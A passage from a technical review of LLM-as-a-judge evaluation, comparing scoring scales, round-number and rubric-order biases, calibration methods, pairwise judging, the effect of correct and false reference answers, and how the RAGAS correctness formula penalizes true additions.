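If scores don't convert cleanly between scales, it makes sense to look for the scale on which model judges agree best with people. Li and colleagues took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The six model judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Both people and models could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 4.3 out of 5.

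The table shows the reliability of each panel's average score, then the agreement between the two panels' averages. The gap is the mean difference between the averages as a share of the scale.

| Scale | ICC, human panel | ICC, model panel | ICC, people against models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

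The 0–5 scale ranked first, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the best choice on average, but it led the 0–100 scale by only 0.013 in the table. When they reran Gemini at four temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied much more than that, from 0.70 to 0.78.

The 0–10 scale did noticeably worse, but the models may not be the main reason, since they agreed with each other slightly better on it than on the other two scales. The reliability of the panel of six male raters fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, and its agreement with the models fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The six female raters' agreement with the models fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Panels of six are too small to support a conclusion about men and women in general, but the pattern suggests that a few raters who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused much of its poor result.

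The best scale also varied by task. These are the ICCs between the human and model averages on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
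| MT-Bench (conversations) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity, and 0–10 was best on MT-Bench, the only one of the six tasks with many answers of a paragraph or more. So although 0–10 had the worst overall result, it did best on the task most like long-form grading. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because with only 25 items, an ICC near 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.75. Testing every scale on the same items removes some of that error from the comparison, but a difference of 0.05 could still easily be chance.

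Agreement with people depended more on the judge than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.60 for Mistral 7B. Changing the scale altered no judge's agreement by more than 0.08. Mistral's agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale, Gemini's was marginally higher on 0–100 than on 0–5, and Llama's was the same on both.

The model judges agreed poorly with each other on open-ended tasks, whichever scale they used. On the 0–5 scale, the model panel's reliability was 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on SummEval. It rose only to 0.68 and 0.63 on the 0–10 scale, and to 0.68 and 0.60 on the 0–100 scale. The human panel stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 throughout. This drop doesn't show in the pooled figures of about 0.95 because the ICC rises when items differ more, and items pooled from six tasks differ greatly. An evaluator who reports one reliability figure for a mixed set of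 tasks could easily miss that the judge is unreliable on the open-ended ones.

### Round numbers, crowded scores and undescribed points

Scores don't convert between scales partly because judges overuse certain numbers. In *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a language model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and the most common was 65. A 100-point scale then works more like a 20-point scale, and probably one with fewer points, since the judge rarely gives the lowest grades.

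Models also favor a few round numbers when they state their confidence. This evidence is indirect, because a model rating its own certainty isn't grading an answer. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and state their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the responses were still multiples of five, compared with about 20% if they had been evenly spread.

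A preference for round numbers does the most damage when the top of the scale isn't one. Kim and colleagues found that on a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5 mini gave a score of exactly 7.0 to 58.5% of answers. Many of these were answers that would have received full marks on an ordinary scale, but 7.0 converts to only 80:

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.80

Compared with scores on a 0-to-100 scale, 81.5% of scores on this range differed by more than 10 points and 57.7% by more than 20. On a range from 3.7 to 4.7, 59.2% differed by more than 10 points and 22.7% by more than 20, and the most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because scores of 90 and 80 are exactly 10 and 20 points below full marks, so a tiny rounding error could put many scores on either side of a threshold.

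Only 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a range from 6 to 7, which is just as narrow as these ranges, so narrowness wasn't the main problem. An awkward maximum wasn't always harmful either. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, 12.1% of scores moved that much, because a judge that goes no higher than 2.0 still covers 95% of the range.

Judges also tend to cluster their scores around one value on ordinary scales. In the same set of experiments, GPT-5 mini gave 5 out of 5 to 78.9% of the answers. The most common score varies by judge. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o gave 4 most often. If most answers share one score, a finer scale helps only if the judge uses the points in between.

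Another possible cause is that the prompt doesn't define the numbers, such as what earns a 7.2 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one, and intermediate scores for partly correct ones. This cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Listing the permitted scores (6.2, 6.3 and so on) helped less, reducing the shares to 25.4% and 93.7% respectively.

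The two benchmarks probably differ because a mathematics answer is often completely right, so a description of the maximum score is enough to grade it. Very few long answers are perfect, and the instruction gives judges no guidance on how far below the maximum to score a good but incomplete one. Short labels may not solve this problem. On MT-Bench, Li and colleagues labeled bands of the scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", and the judges still disagreed.

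Jo and colleagues found that scores moved between scales by almost the same amount whether the prompt was short or included a detailed rubric of criteria. For toxicity, for example, the rubric had the judge score insults, threats and three other aspects before giving an overall score. Both prompts described the low end, middle and high end of the scale, so the experiment didn't test whether those descriptions help.

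Negative numbers can change what a scale seems to measure. On toxicity scales with fractions, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third when the scale was centered on 0, but 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", although it was meant to be the middle. They cite a 1991 survey experiment that found a similar effect in people, who chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. An evaluator grading quality from "none" to "excellent" can avoid the problem by starting at 0 or 1.

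### Rubric order, score labels and scored reference answers

Scores can shift even when the range stays the same and the prompt describes every point. Li, Dou and colleagues used a basic prompt that listed a description of each score from 1 to 5, in that order, and gave no reference answer. They then reversed or shuffled the list, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked with its score. They kept the temperature at 0 throughout.

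The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model answers with human grades.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer marked 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most of GPT-4o's score changes were by a single point. With the list reversed, scores changed by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. A one-point change could still turn a pass into a fail, even though the answer and the criteria were the same.

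Changing the layout changed many of GPT-4o's individual scores but hardly affected its overall agreement with people. Its rank correlation with human grades was 0.567 with the basic prompt, 0.584 with the reversed list, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. The scores from each layout were therefore about equally good, and no single set was the correct one.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as a reversed list or letter grades, and avoiding random order, but their results don't support a general rule. GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench was highest with random order, at 0.595, and Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514. A safer policy is to choose one layout, test it with the judge that will be used, and keep it for every answer being compared. Averaging scores from several layouts might also cancel some of the effect, as averaging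 repeated runs does, but Li, Dou and colleagues didn't test this.

A reference answer with a score attached has a stronger influence. To test this, Li, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers that deserved scores from 1 to 4 and check each other's work. Given one of these, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answer they were grading the same score as the reference. A reference marked 5 didn't have this effect, and it produced the best or nearly the best correlation with human grades for every judge. For GPT-4o, it also changed the most scores, but some of those changes are probably corrections rather than bias, because a full-mark reference shows the judge what a good answer contains.

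The study grew out of a similar problem that Li, Dou and colleagues had while grading a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. An evaluator who adds an example halfway through a project should therefore regrade the earlier answers.

### Correcting for a judge's favorite numbers

If a judge overuses some numbers regardless of the answer, it might be possible to measure that bias and subtract it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure it by asking the model for a random whole number within the scale's range. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B was biased toward the highest score, and Gemma 2 9B was biased toward both ends of the scale.

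They average these probabilities over ten wordings of the request, then use them to adjust the judge's probabilities when it grades an answer:

corrected probability of a score = p × (u / r)^λ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Here p is the judge's original probability of the score, r is the probability of that number in the random-number test, and u is the probability each number would have if the model had no favorites. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge on a scale from 1 to 5 gives an answer a 50% probability of scoring 4 and a 50% probability of scoring 5. In the random-number test, the same model produces 4 with a probability of 20% and 5 with a probability of 40%. Since u is 20% on this scale, setting λ to 1 halves the weight of the 5 and leaves the weight of the 4 unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 67% for a 4 and 33%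 for a 5, and the probability-weighted score falls from 4.5 to 4.33.

The method worked better when the request for a random number followed the grading instructions, because the numbers a model tended to pick changed with the task. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows results for contextual calibration, an older method that measures which scores the judge tends to give by having it grade an empty input such as "N/A".

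| Task | No correction | Random numbers, with grading instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

Much of the improvement comes from one model. On sentence similarity, Llama's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose only from about 0.75 to 0.78. The method may therefore be most useful for improving a judge that performs very poorly.

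The result for chatbot answers, the closest of the four tasks to long-form grading, also shows that the number a judge picks most often at random isn't necessarily the grade it gives most often. On a scale from 0 to 4, human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave 3 to most answers. These models rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction treated it as underused and made it even more likely. Asato and colleagues also needed a sample of human scores to set λ, and an evaluator with such a sample could compare the judge's grades with it directly. The correction also requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

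### Levels, fine scales and direct comparisons

A scale with a few described levels is the easiest to explain and check. If the prompt states what separates a 3 from a 4, a teacher can read an essay and dispute the judge's score. However, many answers end up with the same score. Very short scales can also be less accurate. In Jo and colleagues' sentiment task, three-point whole-number scales had the lowest correlations with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales.

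The 0–5 scale had an advantage in the study by Li and colleagues, but their judges could give fractions, so the result isn't evidence for using only a few levels. Dai and Wang tested confidence ratings and required whole numbers. Their 0–5 scale was the worst of five at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 0–20 was the best, ahead of 0–100. Confidence ratings are only indirect evidence about grading, but the two results are compatible, since a 0–5 range may be fine if the judge can give fractions.

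Research on human raters offers some support for fine scales. Li and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2019 in which people rating machine-written text agreed more closely on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. Jo and colleagues report more divided findings in the wider survey literature, where some researchers found that extra points improved a scale's consistency and others found that too many reduced it.

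A longer scale may not help a model judge, even if it helps people. On a 100-point scale, a person can record a small difference between two essays as 72 and 74, but a judge that gives nearly every essay 65, 70 or 75 will lose that difference. Readers may also take a score of 70 out of 100 to be more precise than it is. Evaluators can check for this problem by counting the different scores the judge gives to a sample of answers. If there are few, a probability-weighted score separates close answers better than a longer scale.

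Another option is to replace the scale with a list of yes-or-no items. This removes the need to define what a score of 3 means, but someone still has to choose the items and decide how much each one counts.

In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, so a preference for round numbers or a crowding of scores near the top of the scale doesn't directly affect the verdict. This suits a developer who has two versions of a chatbot and wants to keep the better one.

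When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the result, as it did when GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. The standard precaution is to run each comparison in both orders, so comparing every pair among ten answers takes 90 calls to the judge instead of 45. Verdicts can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading judges had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

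Pairwise judging also discards the absolute level of quality. The winner of a comparison may be excellent, or it may be the less bad of two failing essays. Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn wins and losses into scores, gives each answer a strength and predicts results from the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

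If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Strengths of 12 and 11 give the same chance, so no number of comparisons between A and B can show which pair of values is right. Li, Dou and colleagues argue that scoring is often more useful in practice than comparison, because an evaluator may have only one answer to judge.

An evaluator can recover some information about absolute quality by adding an answer of known quality to the comparisons. If examiners have agreed that a certain essay only just deserves to pass, an essay that reliably beats it, whichever is shown first, should pass too. This fixes one point on the scale, so a teacher who uses five grades would need at least four such essays, one at each boundary.

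## Deciding whether to give the judge a reference answer

A reference answer can supply facts the judge doesn't know and set the standard an answer has to meet. Suppose a chatbot said James Watson named the central dogma of molecular biology. A judge unsure of the history might miss the error, but a reference that names Francis Crick would expose it. The reference would also show how much detail about translation an answer needs for full marks, which the judge would otherwise have to decide anew for each answer. Both benefits depend on the reference being correct and on the judge using it.

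### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts labeled each of the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect, marking a response incorrect if any part was wrong.

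One question describes a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and asks how it affects the first year's accounts. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years and charges nine months of it, $7,875, to the first year. A judge unfamiliar with the accounting rule might wrongly accept a response that charged only the $3,000 already paid.

Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the experts.

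| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o without a reference agreed with the experts little more than chance would predict on questions it had got wrong. Writing its own reference first didn't help, because that reference was usually wrong too. An expert's reference raised its kappa to 0.81. This is hard to compare with the 0.59 on questions GPT-4o had got right, because kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which differs between the two groups. The comparisons along each row are safer. They suggest that a good reference can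 help more than a bigger judge, since Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references did better than GPT-4o with none.

Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the kappa across all five judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference, and a reference taken from a different question did no measurable harm (0.50). When people edited the expert's reference to make it subtly wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, much lower than with no reference.

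Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Experts took about an hour to write and verify each finance question and its reference. Having a model draft the reference and an expert check it should take less time, and the kappa of 0.61 suggests that little agreement is lost. However, judges were more lenient toward their own responses when they used their own answers as references.

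### Which way judges err without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference, they tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally agreed with the human judgments. Girrbach and colleagues similarly suggest that ratings crowd near the top of the scale because most answers look strong when the judge sees them alone.

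A stronger judge can make the opposite mistake. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had judges mark 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, each two to five sentences long. Many of the questions asked for a statistic such as a median over many published devices, and a program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the answers the judges marked were right.

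| Judge | Extra material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved passages | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

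When Claude judged without the correct answer, it rejected nearly a third of the right answers. Giving it passages from the literature hardly helped, because eight passages can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. Its estimate of overall accuracy, 23.0%, was still close to the true figure, but only because the right answers it rejected roughly offset the wrong answers it accepted. These errors didn't offset each other for the one system that could query the database. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Qwen3-14B gave the top rank to a system that looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time.

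A reference helps most with answers like these, which are short and have a single numerical solution. These answers show that even when the judge is a current model, it needs a reference if it can't work out the answer itself.

### Partial credit for long proofs

Long answers are often partly right, so a judge has to give partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, each scored by experts from 0 to 7. The judges were given the problem and the proof, sometimes with a reference solution, a marking scheme that gave points for each step, or both. The table shows the average gap, in points, between the judge's score and the experts' score.

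| Judge | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference helped every judge, though DeepSeek-R1 only slightly, and the marking scheme helped more. A reference shows a complete proof without showing how many points a partial one should get. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the marking scheme gives 2 points for an argument that two polynomials share a missing term, and it caps the score at 3 if the proof stops there. A judge with only the reference has to set those points itself. Adding the reference to the marking scheme improved only o3's grading, and it made GPT-4o's and Gemini's clearly worse.

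The reference and marking scheme made o3 stricter, but they also raised its scores for strong proofs by 0.8 points. With neither document, it gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a reference or marking scheme can't gauge a proof's progress toward a solution, which would push weak and strong proofs toward the same middling scores.

Part of the marking scheme's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the experts scored the proofs with the same schemes, although they could give credit for valid alternative methods. When o3 received a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved further from the experts' scores.

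### Reports of several thousand words

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets of outputs that average 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 200 for MT-Bench. It includes research reports, scientific surveys, systematic reviews of medical studies, creative writing, and long chains of reasoning that end in an answer. They ran each judge in four settings: with only the question and output, with a rubric added, with reference material added, and with both added. The reference material could be a reference answer, an expert's report or other evidence for the task.

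On the reasoning dataset, accuracy is the share of outputs that the judge and people label the same way, as correct or incorrect. On the other datasets, Chen and colleagues turn scores and rankings into preferences between pairs of outputs for the same task, and accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the experts agree. A tie counts as agreement only if both the judge and the experts have one.

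This rule penalizes judges that often give tied scores. Suppose experts score two reports 71 and 74 out of 100. The rule marks a judge wrong for giving both reports 8 out of 10, just as it would for preferring the weaker report. Accuracy can therefore fall below 50% even when a judge has some ability to rank the reports. On one set of research reports, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 35.4%, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the experts' scores.

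The following table averages accuracy over eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B twice because it ran with and without extended reasoning. Creative writing had no suitable references.

| Task | Neither | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with a final answer (VerifyBench) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Research reports, plain text (DeepResearch Bench) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
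| Research reports with original layout (RealDeepResearch) | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Systematic reviews, insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |

References raised average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7% on tasks other than creative writing. About three-quarters of that gain came from the reasoning task, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 59.8% to 89.2%. Some of this improvement comes from the task's design, because the human labels record whether an output matches the reference answer, and a judge without the reference has to work out the answer first. The outputs also came from a set chosen because strong models disagreed about them.

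References helped much less with reports and reviews. On the research reports with their original layout, the average hardly moved, but individual judges' results changed a good deal. GPT-5.2 rose from 35.5% to 50.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 44.3% to 40.7% and GPT-4o mini from 35.4% to 24.4%. The experts had scored these reports for logical structure, presentation and bias, not for detailed factual accuracy, so a reference may have held little information about the qualities they scored. On the plain-text reports, a reference helped, but a rubric helped about twice as much.

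Adding material can also make the prompt too long for the judge. Chen and colleagues found this was a particular problem when the prompt included references and rubrics as well as a long output. They counted an output as wrong if the judge couldn't process the full prompt or refused to grade it, so some of the losses in the table may reflect the judge's input limit rather than its judgment.

A reference can make a judge less accurate even when it is correct and short. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find the sentences in news summaries that contained errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of sound sentences it did not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. With the original article, the judge scored 0.77. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 0.62,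 because the judge then flagged 70% of the sound sentences instead of 31%. This is probably because a sound sentence may report something in the article that the reference summary leaves out.

On questions with a single right answer, the same kind of experiment had the opposite result, and the reference answer helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 with no extra material, 0.85 with the relevant background text and 0.92 with the reference answer alone. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable answers. The evidence for harm comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, but the LongJudgeBench results fit this pattern.

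### Whether judges follow the reference

A correct reference is useful only if the judge grades by it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges false references. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one. For example, a random swap replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and a plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge then graded an answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the false one. Its task was to accept an answer only if it matched the reference in the prompt.

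The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the swap.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

GPT-4o could have scored 49.8% without guessing, because half the answers on this test should fail and a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score close to 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the false reference. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, so GPT-4o may have been rejecting those as untrue and rejecting the true answers for contradicting the reference. Llama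 scored 36.2%, less than it would have by rejecting every answer, so it must also have accepted some true answers that the reference contradicted.

Judges seem to lose accuracy because the false reference conflicts with what they learned in training. When Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge had got wrong and used its mistaken answer as the false reference, the loss almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the instructions when the reference matched their own answer. They followed false references less often on long-settled facts than on fast-changing ones, which they had probably learned less firmly.

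Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. With random swaps on SciQ, accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt and by 34.1 points under a more direct instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points, and it also increased the drop from random swaps on two of the other three datasets. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better without special prompts, so newer judges may have less of this problem. Every answer in the experiment depended on one name or term, so the results don't show what a judge does when a single claim in a long reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge.

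Judges can follow a false reference too readily when they have no belief of their own about the answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check the values that AI agents pass to other programs, such as a rental car's identification number, which a judge can't know from training. When the prompt included excerpts from the agent's history that contained a wrong value, three of four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the fourth and largest accepted only 2. The low kappa that Krumdick and colleagues found with subtly wrong finance references is also consistent with judges accepting false references too readily.

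Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a fault even when the reference is false. They argue that the judge's job is to apply the standard it receives. Facts change after a model's training ends, and some tests deliberately use invented facts, so a judge that overrules the reference may be relying on outdated or irrelevant information. The opposite view also has some support, since Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the response correctly. That could be useful, given that 15 of 40 MT-Bench references were faulty.

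The case for making the judge follow the reference, even when it disagrees, seems stronger when people have checked the references. A judge is most likely to need a reference on questions it can't answer, and its objections deserve the least trust on those questions. An evaluator can also correct a false reference once and fix the grading of every answer to that question, but may never notice that a judge has overruled a true one. A possible compromise is to have the judge grade by the reference and report any disagreement separately for a person to check, though none of these studies tested this.

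Some prompts allow the judge limited discretion. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, tells the judge to assume that the reference contains everything a perfect answer needs. The judge should generally deduct marks for departures from the reference unless it is certain that they are legally correct and relevant. This makes the status of the reference clear, but a correct answer could still lose marks if the judge isn't certain about it.

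### When a reference is worth giving

An evaluator should give the judge a reference answer when someone has checked it and every good answer would have to match it on the points that earn marks. The lease calculation and the question of who named the central dogma both meet this test. A whole research report usually doesn't, because another good report could choose different evidence and organize it differently. For checking factual accuracy, the source documents are a better standard than a summary of them, if they contain enough to settle the claim. For partial credit, the evaluator must tell the judge how much each part is worth.

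A reference answer helps most on questions the judge can't answer itself. An evaluator can identify these by having the judge answer a sample of questions without help. If experts find most of its answers wrong, its unaided grades on similar questions deserve little trust. If most are right, a reference may still help, but less. The evaluator can then have the judge grade the same sample with and without references, and an expert can check whether any changes in the verdicts are improvements.

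*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, prompts its judge to assess how well an answer agrees with the reference solution. An evaluator can test whether a judge follows this instruction by submitting three texts as if they were students' answers: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. The first should get close to full marks and the other two very few. If the solution to the wrong case scores well, the judge is probably rewarding legal style instead of comparing the answer with the reference.

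## Grading correct answers that go beyond the reference

A judge that follows its reference closely can take marks off a correct answer. The answer may add true facts that the reference leaves out, reach the right conclusion by another valid method, or be more general or more specific than the reference. It may also contradict a reference that is wrong. These problems need different remedies, but they look alike to a judge that only compares the two texts, because in each case the answer contains statements with no match in the reference.

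### How one formula penalizes true additions

Some grading software turns the comparison into a formula. RAGAS, an open-source library, evaluates systems that search documents before writing an answer. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, set out how it works. A model splits the answer and the reference into statements and sorts them into three groups. True positives (TP) appear in both texts, false positives (FP) only in the answer, and false negatives (FN) only in the reference. The score is

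correctness = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

RAGAS bases 75% of its answer-correctness score on comparing the statements in the answer with those in the reference, and 25% on how similar the two texts are overall. It counts any statement absent from the reference as a false positive, without checking whether the statement is true.

Suppose the reference on the central dogma contains four facts: information passes from DNA to RNA to protein, transcription makes the RNA, translation makes the protein, and Francis Crick named the idea. One answer gives all four and adds six true facts, such as that ribosomes carry out translation and that some viruses copy RNA back into DNA. It scores 4 / (4 + 0.5 × 6), or 0.57. Another answer leaves out Crick and adds nothing. It scores 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.86. Even with only two true additions, the complete answer would score 0.80, below the incomplete one.

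The obvious alternative is recall, TP / (TP + FN), which ignores additions. Recall reverses the ranking, giving the long answer 1.00 and the short one 0.75. However, it would also give 1.00 to an answer that added six false claims to the same four facts, or pages of padding.

Recall also doesn't help with the other three kinds of correct answer. The table shows the results for a reference with four statements and a judge that matches statements strictly.

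| Answer | TP | FP | FN | Formula | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with six true additions | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Correct, by a four-step method that shares only the conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct, with two facts stated more generally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct, contradicting one error in the reference | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Incomplete, with three facts and no additions | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

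The formula scores the incomplete answer higher than all four correct ones. An answer that uses a different method loses the most points, because every step that isn't in the reference counts as an error and every step of the reference counts as an omission.

The counts also depend on how finely the model splits the text. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that says Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. The paper's method splits it into three statements, for the country, the city and the year. If the reference names only the country, a correct answer that also gives the city and year could produce two false positives from one sentence.

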